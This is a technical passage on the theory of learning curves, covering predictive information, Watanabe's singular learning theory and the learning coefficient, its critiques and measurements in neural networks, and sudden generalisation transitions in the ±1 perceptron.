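| Positive share of the prior, no gap above it | Approaches a constant | Proportional to 1/n² |
| Positive share of the prior, with a gap above it | Approaches a constant | Falls exponentially |
| Density exp(−B/D^μ) | Proportional to n^(μ/(μ+1)) | Proportional to n^(−1/(μ+1)) |

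### Predictive information

Bialek and colleagues use the growth of −ln Z to measure the complexity of a data source. They define predictive information as the information that the examples seen so far provide about all future examples. The entropy of n examples has a part proportional to n, which is the randomness that remains even when the source is known, and a part that grows more slowly. The slower part is the predictive information, and it equals the average of −ln Z measured relative to the truth. Its rate of growth with n is the learning curve.

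Suppose someone picks a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and tosses it 1,000 times. The results contain about 726 bits of information on average, but only 4.4 of those bits help to predict later tosses. For any source, the fraction of the information that helps with prediction goes to zero as the number of observations grows.

The predictive information can level off, grow logarithmically or grow as a power of n. Bialek and colleagues found all three behaviours in simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins. In the first chain, each spin interacted only with its neighbours, with a fixed strength, so the latest spin contained everything useful for predicting the next one, and the information levelled off. In the second, they redrew the strength at random every 400,000 spins, which left one parameter to learn, and the information grew logarithmically.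 In the third, they also let distant spins interact. Longer stretches of the chain then revealed weaker and weaker interactions, and the information grew as a power of n.

They also saw hints that language belongs to the power-law class, and later work on language models supports this. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, which describes how word frequency falls with rank. Under stated assumptions, it derives a power law for vocabulary growth, then one for the entropy of text, and finally one for the loss of a model trained on that text.

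*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent of power-law learning. The gap between the uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word) and its limit shrinks as ℓ^(−γ), where ℓ is the length of the preceding text. Correlations between tokens a distance d apart weaken as d^(−c). A correlation of size r stands out from sampling noise only after about 1/r² tokens, so n tokens of training data reveal correlations up to a distance of about n^(1/(2c)). The excess loss should therefore fall as n^(−γ/(2c)). Both exponents come from measurements, with no further fitting, and the prediction matched the learning curves of trained models at several context lengths. These results support power-law learning, but they do not test the density exp(−B/D^μ), because the prediction starts from the statistics of text, not from a prior over hypotheses.

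### When the logarithmic law fails

Bialek and colleagues attach two conditions to the (K/2) ln n law. The fluctuations they dropped from the energy must be small, and the prior must not give a large share of its weight to hypotheses whose divergence is well above zero, because these could outweigh the few hypotheses near the truth. They relate the first condition to the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, roughly the largest number of points that a class of hypotheses can label in every possible way. The law holds only when n is much larger than this dimension, which can exceed the number of parameters.

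The example has one parameter, α, and an infinite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. Data points x between 0 and 2π have probability proportional to exp(−sin αx), so they cluster near the crests of a wave with frequency α. The prior for α is uniform between 0 and some large maximum. For a small sample, some wrong and very high frequency almost always has a crest near every point, so it fits the data better than the true frequency.

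Nearly all wrong frequencies have about the same divergence from the truth, 0.45, so this example also violates the second condition. Suppose the maximum frequency is a million and the true α is large. Frequencies close to the truth then hold a share of the prior that shrinks as 1/√n and is already below one in a million at n = 2. If we use D in the partition function, we predict that they outweigh the wrong ones after about 35 examples. Some wrong frequencies happen to fit the sample well, and allowing for these fluctuations raises the number to about 75. After that, −ln Z grows as ½ ln n, as expected for one parameter. Widening the prior delays this logarithmic growth, and Bialek and colleagues note that with some sufficiently wide priors a learner would never reach it in practice.

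## What changes when many parameter settings give the same predictions?

The K/2 law assumes that the loss rises in every direction from the best parameter setting, which is usually false for neural networks. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, only the product of the weights affects the output. If the true product is 1, the settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all predict perfectly, and the best settings form a curve. If the true product is 0, every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is perfect, and the best settings form two lines that cross at the origin. More data narrow the posterior around these lines but never concentrate it at a single point.

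Watanabe calls a model regular, for a given source of data, if exactly one parameter setting minimises the expected loss and the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Any other model is singular. Models with hidden layers or unobserved variables, such as neural networks and mixtures, are generally singular.

Jesse Hoogland lists several kinds of redundancy in neural networks in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023). Swapping two hidden neurons leaves the output unchanged, but this only produces separate copies of the same solution. Other redundancies are continuous. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so we can multiply the weights into it by any positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number without changing the network's output. This rescaling is possible at every setting of the weights.

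A third kind of redundancy depends on what the network has to learn. Suppose a neuron has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and the network can represent the target without it. When the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weights can take any values without changing the predictions. The data then constrain one direction instead of 101, so the neuron adds at most ½ to the model's effective complexity, rather than the 50.5 given by the K/2 law.

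### Finding λ from a volume

To find the right count, we can measure how much of the prior lies at low loss. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior on settings whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible. In a regular model, V shrinks as ε^(K/2). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the general form for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is the multiplicity, a whole number between 1 and K.

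For a single weight w with loss w^(2k) and a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/(2k)). The fraction of the prior in that range is also ε^(1/(2k)), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/(2k). A larger k makes the minimum flatter and λ smaller.

Now take the loss w₁²w₂², with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1 in each weight. The loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| is below s = √ε. If |w₁| is less than s, any w₂ will do, which contributes a share s. For a larger |w₁|, |w₂| must be less than s/|w₁|, and integrating this from s to 1 contributes s ln(1/s). Hence

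V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)),

which means that λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing of the two lines, where the region of low loss is widest.

| Loss | Share of the prior with loss below one millionth | λ | m | K/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.001 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 0.032 | ¼ | 1 | ½ |
| w⁶ | 0.1 | 1/6 | 1 | ½ |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.0000008 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | 0.001 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
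| w₁²w₂² | 0.008 | ½ | 2 | 1 |

The last loss has about 10,000 times as much low-loss volume as w₁² + w₂², although both have two parameters.

Watanabe gives two rules for combining such results when separate groups of parameters have separate losses. If the total loss is the sum of the separate losses, its λ is the sum of their λs. If the total loss is their product, its λ is the smallest of their λs. Both rules match the table, where w₁² + w₂² has λ = ½ + ½ and w₁²w₂² has λ = ½.

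Most losses are more complicated than simple sums or products, but a change of variables can turn them into products. For w₁² + w₂², let w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the area element dw₁ dw₂ becomes |u| du dv. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so only the powers of u matter. If the loss contains u^(2k) and the area element contains |u|^h, then λ = (h + 1)/(2k). Here k = h = 1, so λ = 1. Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable substitutions exist for every analytic loss, meaning one that equals its power series near each point. In general, λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all the new variables, and m is the largest number of variables that share this value at one point.

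### Watanabe's free-energy formula

In the partition function, the Boltzmann factor suppresses settings whose excess loss is much more than 1/n, so Z is roughly V(1/n) times exp(−nL₀), where L₀ is the lowest expected loss. Taking logarithms gives Watanabe's formula, which holds for averages over training sets:

−ln Z = nL₀ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + lower-order terms.

For the loss w₁²w₂², the exact value of −ln Z rises by 1.96 as n goes from 10,000 to a million. The λ ln n term alone gives a rise of 2.30, and including the ln ln n term lowers this to 1.90. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the rise over the same range is 4.61.

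Watanabe also requires the variance of the excess loss on a single example to be at most a constant times its mean. Without this condition, the free energy can behave differently.

The formula gives an expected excess loss of about λ/n on the next example for a learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior. This is the K/(2n) law with λ in place of K/2. A Gibbs learner has an excess loss of (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. Watanabe shows that the generalisation error exceeds the training error by 2ν/n on average, and we can estimate ν from how much the log-likelihood of each example varies over the posterior. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν are both K/2, so the Gibbs learner's excess loss is K/n.

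The reduction in λ below K/2 depends on the prior being positive at the singular settings. Jeffreys' prior, which is designed to express ignorance, is zero there because the Fisher information is degenerate. Watanabe notes that λ is then at least K/2, so the advantage of redundancy is lost.

LaMont and Wiggins use "learning coefficient" for γ, which is twice λ. For a regular model, γ = K and λ = K/2. Their learning capacity is γ/2 when n is large, so it then equals λ.

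LaMont and Wiggins give the example of a singular model in which a sample mixes two chemical species that decay at unknown rates k₁ and k₂ and make up unknown fractions p₁ and p₂. Since the fractions add up to one, the model has three free parameters. If p₂ is zero, k₂ has no effect on the predictions, and if the two rates are equal, the fractions have no effect. LaMont and Wiggins computed the learning capacity numerically for 100 observed lifetimes. With equal fractions and rates of 1 and 10, it was 1.5, half the number of parameters. With the second species absent, it was 0.61, close to the 0.5 of a model with one parameter. The model's complexity therefore depends on the distribution that generated the data.

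### Regions in competition

A large network has many low-loss regions, each with its own lowest loss and its own λ. Watanabe divides the parameter space into such regions and gives region k the free energy

F_k = nL_k + λ_k ln n,

ignoring smaller terms. The region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F_k). A higher loss costs a region an amount proportional to n, while a higher λ costs it only an amount proportional to ln n. Simple regions can therefore win at first, but accurate ones win in the end.

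Suppose one region has λ = 1 and a lowest loss 0.02 above the overall minimum, and another has λ = 5 and reaches that minimum. The odds in favour of the first region, which is simpler, are n⁴ exp(−0.02n), and they fall to 1 at about n = 1,460. In the table, losses are measured from the overall minimum, and each region's expected loss is its own lowest loss plus λ/n.

| Examples n | Probability of the simpler region | Expected excess loss, simpler region | Expected excess loss, accurate region |
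|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| 1,300 | 94% | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| 1,460 | 49% | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| 1,600 | 8% | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| 2,000 | 0.007% | 0.021 | 0.003 |

The accurate region predicts better from 200 examples onwards, but the posterior does not move there until 1,400. This is because the free energy is the total loss from predicting every example in turn, so it still includes the accurate region's poor early predictions. Watanabe points out more generally that the posterior need not select the region with the lowest generalisation error.

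The formula omits constants that depend on the prior. If the accurate region has a hundredth of the prior probability we assumed, the crossover moves from about 1,460 examples to about 1,720.

If two regions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ has more posterior probability at every large n. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference internal model selection, which is Watanabe's term. To apply the idea to a trained network, we need a λ for the solution that training found, which may be only a local minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes how Lau and colleagues define one by measuring V(ε) only inside a ball around the solution. The resulting exponent is the local learning coefficient.

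### Does λ explain why neural networks generalise?

Neural networks often have more than enough parameters to memorise their training data. Levine cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 small colour photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers, that is about 103,000 parameters. The puzzle is why networks this large or larger still predict well on new examples.

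Hoogland argues that more complex singularities mean fewer effective parameters, and therefore simpler functions that generalise better. The 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* repeats the claim that degeneracy explains generalisation. Hoogland's main doubt is whether Bayesian results apply to networks trained by gradient descent. He also points out that real data never come from a distribution the network can represent exactly. He is less worried that the formula describes the limit of infinite data, because a few trillion tokens seem to him much closer to infinity than to zero.

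In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse disputes that a small λ implies a simple function. His example is a machine that learns polynomials of degree at most four, where the coefficient of x^j is a product of j + 1 parameters, for 15 parameters in total. Given one data point at (1, 1), Skalse says that x⁴ has a smaller λ than the constant function 1, which is the natural guess.

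This example does not work under Watanabe's rules, because each of the five coefficients contributes ½ to λ whether it is zero or not. Every polynomial in the class therefore has λ = 5/2 once the data determine it. The constant 1 has a slight advantage over x⁴ because its multiplicity is higher.

But a simpler machine does support Skalse's point. Let f(x) = (1 + w³)x⁴, where w is the only parameter. If the target is x⁴, the best setting is w = 0 and the loss rises as w⁶, so λ = 1/6. If the target is the constant 0, the best setting is w = −1 and the loss rises quadratically, so λ = ½. This machine therefore needs three times as many examples to learn the constant 0 as to learn x⁴ equally well. λ measures how hard a function is to learn within a particular model, which need not match anyone's idea of how simple the function is.

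The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, largely accepted this in his replies to Skalse. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. But he said it gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and reduces that question to why they have a low L₀, λ and ν on such data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. He prefers to study the map from parameters to functions, and argues that in neural networks simple functions occupy exponentially more of the parameter space than complex ones.

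Skalse also objects that classical theory already explains why learners generalise when data are unlimited, but the size of λ matters at ordinary sample sizes too. For the image classifier with 298,542 weights and 50,000 training examples, K/(2n) gives an excess loss of 3.0. This is worse than guessing uniformly among its ten classes, which gives a loss of 2.3. The classifier's actual total loss is 0.43. The theory allows for such a gap, but whether λ is small enough to explain it still has to be checked.

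Researchers can calculate λ exactly only for simple models. Watanabe lists results for small neural networks, deep linear networks, mixtures, matrix factorisation and Boltzmann machines. According to Murfet, λ for deep linear networks stays bounded however many layers they have. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds at singular points, where an earlier formula does not directly apply. For larger models, researchers have to estimate λ from experiments.

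### Learning capacity in trained networks

Chen and colleagues identify their learning capacity C with λ, because an excess loss of λ/n gives C = λ. They trained 100 networks at each sample size, using four random subsets of the data, each split into five folds, with five networks per split.

| Network | Task | Weights | Learning capacity C | C as a share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
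| AllCNN | Photographs | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide-ResNet | Photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| Recurrent network | Text | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
| LSTM | Text | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

Chen and colleagues also trained one architecture, with 78,902 weights, on artificial tasks of varying difficulty. A random teacher network labelled the inputs, and they controlled how many directions the inputs effectively varied in. The capacity was 1,117 on the hardest task and 70 on the easiest. Since the number of weights was the same each time, this is strong evidence against measuring capacity by counting weights.

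They also examined double descent, in which test loss rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows. Test loss showed no second descent when plotted against learning capacity instead of the number of weights. At a fixed sample size, networks with lower capacity tended to have lower loss on digits (rank correlation 0.40) and photographs (0.22), but not on text (−0.03), so capacity did not help to choose between language models.

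These measurements do not test Watanabe's formula directly. C equals λ only once the excess loss follows λ/n, and Chen and colleagues measured networks trained by gradient descent, not averages over a posterior. When they sampled with a noisy form of training instead, they got much larger capacities, though these were still a small fraction of the number of weights.

### The local learning coefficient in language models

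Training hundreds of copies of a large language model would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate λ from a single trained one. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss at inverse temperature nβ is λ/(nβ), just as each direction of motion in a gas has an average energy of T/2. Multiplying the excess by nβ therefore gives λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) writes the estimate for a transformer with trained weights w* as

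λ̂ = nβ (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)),

where w comes from the distribution proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). In this formula γ is the strength of a tether that keeps the samples near w*, and has nothing to do with LaMont and Wiggins's γ. The samples come from Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step.

Watanabe sets β = 1/ln n. The average total loss is then nL₀ + λ/β = nL₀ + λ ln n. These are the leading terms of −ln Z, so one sampling run at that temperature is enough to estimate the evidence.

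Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the most detailed test so far, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, at 154 points during its training, on the task of predicting the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. For each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 blocks of ordinary neurons), they set the output weights to zero, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and compared this change with the component's estimated λ.

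At the end of training, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, so components with a higher λ generally mattered more to the task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues had used only artificial strings to identify the components responsible for the task, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the result does not yet support using λ to find important components in ordinary text.

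Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard estimator. At its usual settings, Langevin dynamics moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the tether was strong enough to prevent this, it alone determined the samples. Others have applied such estimates to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they say this work had no reference for how far the samples could safely move.

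Their own samples stayed where the predictions barely changed. The loss there was almost exactly quadratic, and the next correction contributed only 0.03% of the estimate, so the estimate was a count of the directions in which the loss curves steeply enough to matter at a given inverse temperature. This count kept growing as the inverse temperature rose, whereas a true λ would have levelled off. In the upper part of the range, a tenfold increase in inverse temperature roughly quadrupled the count.

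A regular model can behave the same way. Suppose it has K = 1,000,000 parameters, with curvatures of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and a prior of width 1. A direction with curvature μ adds ½ × nμ/(1 + nμ) to the estimate, so the total is about 78 at n = 10,000 and 785 at n = 1,000,000. The limit is K/2, or 500,000, but getting close to it would take far more than 10¹² examples. The estimate is therefore far below K/2 at any practical n, even though the model has no redundancy.

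Dmitry Vaintrob makes a broader version of this objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory). He accepts that Watanabe's formula is correct for a fixed model and enough data, but says that large networks could need an amount of data exponential in some power of the number of parameters. He also points out that a tiny change to the loss can remove an exact singularity. For example, the loss w⁴ has λ = ¼, but w⁴ + 0.000001w² has λ = ½.

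The fragility alone does little harm. The added term matters only where the loss is below about 10⁻¹², so until n reaches about 10¹² the second model behaves as if λ were ¼. An approximate singularity can be treated as exact if a wide gap separates the steep directions from the nearly flat ones. Vaintrob's stronger point is that trained networks often lack such a gap. The singular values of their weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, fall off gradually as a power law. He argues that no cutoff between "large" and "essentially zero" values then gives even roughly the right free energy.

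Vaintrob's other example is a network that learns modular addition, as on a clock face. A theory based on the average behaviour of many neurons predicts its free energy, and experiments match the prediction. No singularity can account for the leading term, because it involves a numerical integral over the distribution of neurons, whereas λ is always a rational number. He thinks the experiments on λ̂ have produced valuable results, but he would rather call the quantity they measure a heat capacity.

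## Why can generalisation improve suddenly as examples are added?

A learner with one correct rule, 20 nearly correct ones and 1,000 that only guess improves gradually, because each group of wrong rules disappears over a range of sample sizes. Most models have far more hypotheses, and the number usually grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This growth can confine the improvement to a very narrow range of sample sizes.

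Suppose a class has one correct rule and 2^N wrong rules, each of which errs on half of the inputs, independently of the others. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong rules, so about 2^(N−n) are left after n examples. With N = 10, a learner that picks at random among the rules that fit every example has an average error of 28% after 9 examples and 11% after 11. With N = 1,000, its average error is still 50% after 900 examples but less than 10⁻³⁰ after 1,100.

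In the thermodynamic limit, N and n go to infinity while their ratio α = n/N stays fixed. The error curve in this example then becomes a step, from 50% below α = 1 to zero above it. The change takes only a handful of examples around n = N however large N is, so its width in α shrinks to zero.

### From error shells to two curves

Haussler and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite classes that contain the true rule. They use the shell count to bound the chance that any rule above a chosen error survives. Textbook bounds are looser because they treat every rule above that error as if it were only just above it. In the class of 1,021 rules, the shell-count bound gives 90% confidence that only the correct rule is left after 51 examples, compared with 88 for the textbook bound.

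The next step puts the expected number of survivors from a shell of Q(ε) rules in exponential form:

Q(ε)(1 − ε)ⁿ = exp(ln Q(ε) + n ln(1 − ε)).

The first term in the exponent is an entropy and the second is the cost of surviving n examples. To compare them as the model grows, Haussler and colleagues choose a scale t(N), the sample size at which the two are of similar size. For a perceptron t(N) is N, but for other classes it can be much smaller. They then find a continuous function s(ε) such that ln Q(ε) is at most t(N)s(ε) for all large N, and they redefine α as n/t(N). Each shell now contributes at most

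exp(t(N) [s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

Where −α ln(1 − ε) is greater than the entropy s(ε), the bracket is negative and the shell's contribution vanishes as N grows. Let ε* be the largest error at which s(ε) is at least −α ln(1 − ε). For any small τ > 0, the bracket is below some negative number −Δ at every error beyond ε* + τ. Together, the shells beyond ε* + τ contribute at most their number times exp(−t(N)Δ), which goes to zero if the number of shells grows more slowly than exponentially in t(N).

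The theorem follows. With probability approaching one, every rule that fits all αt(N) examples has an error of at most ε* + τ. Geometrically, ε* is the rightmost point where the two curves cross. Crossings further left don't affect the bound, because the shells between them and ε* may still contain rules that fit all the examples.

### Humps, jumps and shadows

The cost curve is nearly a straight line through the origin with slope α. Adding examples makes it steeper, which moves its rightmost crossing with s(ε) to the left. If s(ε) = 1 for all ε, the crossing is at ε = 1 − exp(−1/α), so the bound falls smoothly from 63% at α = 1 to 9.5% at α = 10.

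A hump in s(ε) produces a jump in the rightmost crossing. As α increases, the line tilts and this crossing moves up the right side of the hump and over the top. At some α the line just touches the hump, and for any larger α it passes above. The rightmost crossing then jumps to the next hump on the left, or to zero if there is none.

Whether learning ends with a jump depends on how s(ε) rises from zero. If it rises more slowly than a straight line, as ε² does, every cost line lies above it near ε = 0, and the last jump takes the error to zero. If it rises as √ε, the curve and the cost line always cross at some nonzero error, which falls as 1/α².

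One hump can also hide another, an effect Haussler and colleagues call shadowing. Suppose a class has three groups of wrong rules, each with a single error rate ε, so each hump is a spike. A group disappears when α reaches its entropy divided by −ln(1 − ε).

| Error of the group | Entropy s per parameter | Group disappears at α |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 1.90 |

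The bound stays at 50% until α = 1, then drops to 10%, and reaches zero at α = 1.9. It skips 30% because the examples eliminate the rules with that error before they eliminate the guessing rules. If the rules with 30% error had an entropy of 0.45, some would survive until α = 1.26 and the curve would have an extra step.

The bound describes the worst surviving rule, and the error of a randomly chosen survivor can fall after fewer examples. With 100 parameters and 90 examples, about 1,000 rules with 50% error and 37,000 rules with 10% error are expected to survive in this class. A learner that picks a survivor at random will usually get one of the better rules, although the bound is still 50%.

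Haussler and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is needed because a jump in an upper bound does not prove that the true error jumps. For almost any s(ε), they construct a class in which every rule of error ε agrees with the target on a fraction 1 − 2ε of the inputs. On the remaining 2ε, each rule is a different parity function, which equals 1 when a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Only examples from that part can eliminate these rules, and eliminating 2^(sN) parity functions takes at least sN examples. Some rule of error ε is therefore likely to survive until 2αε exceeds s(ε), with s now in bits. The line 2αε behaves much like the cost curve, so jumps and shadows do occur in some classes.

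### The perceptron with ±1 weights

The standard natural example is the Ising perceptron, whose N weights must each be +1 or −1. A student that differs from its teacher in j weights is at Hamming distance j from it, and their overlap is 1 − 2j/N. For inputs equally likely to point in any direction, the student's error is arccos(1 − 2j/N)/π. Students at the same distance form a shell around the teacher. For N = 100, some of the shells are as follows.

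| Wrong weights | Students in the shell | Error | Examples until one survivor is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.4% | 70 |
| 5 | 75 million | 14% | 117 |
| 15 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 25% | 137 |
| 30 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 37% | 127 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 50% | 96 |

Students with about 15 wrong weights survive the most examples. Students with fewer wrong weights make fewer mistakes, but there are too few of them for any to survive as long. Even one wrong weight gives an error of 6.4%, so every imperfect student has at least that much error.

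In the thermodynamic limit the entropy per weight is

s(ε) = H(sin²(πε/2)), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy curve has a single hump and rises from zero roughly as ε² ln(1/ε), more slowly than a straight line. The bound on generalisation error is 50% at α = 1, 43% at α = 1.2 and 32% at α = 1.4, then drops from 25% to zero at α = 1.448. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida had already found this critical value, and Haussler and colleagues added a bound on the whole learning curve.

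The left crossing of the curves marks the lowest error among the surviving students other than the teacher. At α = 1.2 it is at 12%, so these students all have errors between 12% and 43%. At α = 1.4 the range is 19% to 32%, and it shrinks to nothing at α = 1.448.

The true transition comes earlier, at about 1.245 according to the replica method, which averages the logarithm of Z over training sets. Computer enumeration of every student for up to 32 weights is consistent with this value. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the replica formula for this perceptron and calculated a threshold of 1.249. Between 1.249 and 1.448, the expected number of survivors is misleading because a few rare training sets that leave enormous numbers of students raise the average. With 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples,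 the expected number is about 10²⁰, but a typical training set leaves only the teacher.

Bounds that use only the size of the class are much looser. They guarantee an error of at most about N ln 2/n, which ensures perfect generalisation only when it falls below the error of a student with one wrong weight, about 0.64/√N. The required n therefore grows as N^(3/2). For 1,000 weights it is about 34,000 examples, compared with 1,448 from the shell count.

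Small imperfections can remove the jump. If no student matches the teacher exactly, a poor student can beat the best one on the training set by luck, so each example counts less against poor students. Haussler and colleagues therefore replace the penalty per example, −ln(1 − ε), with −ln(1 − (√ε − √ε₀)²), where ε is the student's error and ε₀ is the lowest error any student can reach. For ε₀ = 5%, the penalty for a student with an error of 25% falls from 0.29 to 0.08. They tested this on a class that excludes students too similar to the teacher, and their bound had no jump when ε₀ was above 1.2%. When they instead added noise to the inputs and used a tighter penalty function, the jump disappeared at about 2%.

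### Two targets, one class of rules

The scale t(N) need not be the number of parameters. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs "yes" if every bit in a chosen set is 1. With N input bits there are 2^N such sets. Haussler and colleagues compare two targets, assuming all inputs are equally likely.

The first target always answers "yes". A conjunction of i bits is wrong unless all i bits are 1, so its error is 1 − 2^(−i) and it survives n examples with probability 2^(−in). There are at most N^i such conjunctions, so the expected number that survive is at most N^i × 2^(−in), which falls below 1 once n exceeds log₂N, whatever the value of i. On the scale t(N) = log₂N, the entropy curve is −ln(1 − ε). The cost curve coincides with it at α = 1, where the bound on the error drops abruptly from 100% to zero.

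In this case, every example has the label "yes", so it rules out any conjunction that includes a bit equal to 0 in that example. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining bits. With N = 1,024, about 32 bits remain after five examples, and the conjunction of all 32 is almost always wrong. The probability that no bits remain is 37% after ten examples and 94% after 14. A bound based on the size of the class would require about 1,000 examples.

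The second target outputs "no" for every input. A conjunction of i bits is wrong only when all i bits are 1, so its error is 2^(−i), and long conjunctions are nearly always right. The number of conjunctions of i bits also grows with i up to N/2. The entropy curve becomes ln(1/ε), which is highest near zero error. The cost line therefore always crosses it, and the bound falls slowly, roughly as (ln α)/α. The bound is 50% at α = 1, 17% at α = 10 and 3% at α = 100. For N = 1,024, these values of α mean 10, 100 and 1,000 examples.

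The two problems have the same class, inputs and number of rules, and differ only in the distribution of errors around the target. For the ±1 perceptron, this distribution is the same for every target, because each student has the same number of neighbours at each distance.

### Continuous weights learn gradually

If the weights can take any value, the perceptron has students arbitrarily close to the teacher, and the jump disappears. Biehl compares the two cases in the high-temperature limit, where the typical student's overlap R with the teacher minimises αε(R) − s(R). Here α stands for βn/N, so its values cannot be compared with the thresholds above.

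With continuous weights, the entropy is ½ ln(1 − R²), which goes to minus infinity as R approaches 1. Close to the teacher it behaves like ln ε, so reducing the error ε from 2% to 1% lowers the entropy as much as reducing it from 20% to 10%, but lowers the energy only a tenth as much. The free-energy minimum therefore always lies at some positive error and moves smoothly as α grows. It is at R = α/√(α² + π²), and the error approaches 1/α when α is large.

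With ±1 weights, the entropy is H((1 − R)/2), which is zero at the teacher. Moving away from the teacher raises the energy in proportion to ε, while the entropy grows only as ε² ln(1/ε). The teacher is therefore a local minimum of the free energy at every α > 0. At small α there is a deeper minimum among imperfect students. The two minima are equally deep at α ≈ 1.69, and the minimum among imperfect students disappears at α ≈ 2.08.

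| α = βn/N | Continuous weights | ±1 weights, lowest minimum | ±1 weights, other minimum with error above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 39% | None |
| 1.5 | 36% | 33% | None |
| 1.8 | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| 2.0 | 32% | 0% | 24% |
| 2.1 | 31% | 0% | None |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | None |

### Why a learner can stay stuck past the threshold

A minimum that is not the lowest is a metastable state. Water can stay liquid below 0 °C in such a state because the first small ice crystals are less stable than the liquid, even though ice in bulk is more stable.

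With 1,000 weights of ±1 and α = 1.8, the free energy, multiplied by β and divided by the number of weights, is zero at the teacher and 0.031 at the imperfect minimum. The teacher is therefore about exp(31), or 10¹³, times as probable as all the students around the imperfect minimum combined. Between the two minima, the free energy reaches 0.065 at students with an error of about 10%, which are about 10¹⁵ times less probable than the imperfect group. To get from the imperfect minimum to the teacher, training that changes one weight at a time has to pass through these students, which in practice never happens. Biehl notes that simulated training shows the resulting hysteresis, in which the error at a given α depends on whether α was rising or falling.

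Equilibrium theory gives the point from which the right answer is the most probable one, but an algorithm may need more examples to find it. For the ±1 perceptron without training noise, Barbier and colleagues calculate when approximate message passing succeeds. This algorithm keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight and repeatedly corrects them against all the examples. In the limit of large N, its progress can be followed exactly, because it stops at stationary points of the same free energy that determines the equilibrium. Starting with no information, it stops at the imperfect state until α = 1.493.

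| Threshold for the ±1 perceptron | Examples per weight | Examples for 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher fits a typical training set | 1.249 | 1,249 |
| The shell count guarantees this | 1.448 | 1,448 |
| Message passing finds the teacher | 1.493 | 1,493 |
| Metastable states persist at least this far, by an earlier estimate | 1.628 | 1,628 |
| Bounds from the size of the class | Grows as √N | About 34,000 |

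Physicists had found the value 1.493 decades earlier but attached no meaning to it. Barbier and colleagues call the range from 1.249 to 1.493 the hard phase. They knew of no efficient algorithm that does better there and tend to think none exists, though nobody had proved this. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that solve the problem outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight. Below the window, many students fit the data, and the ones these algorithms find generalise better than the typical student in the replica calculation. An equilibrium calculation can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well an algorithm generalises.

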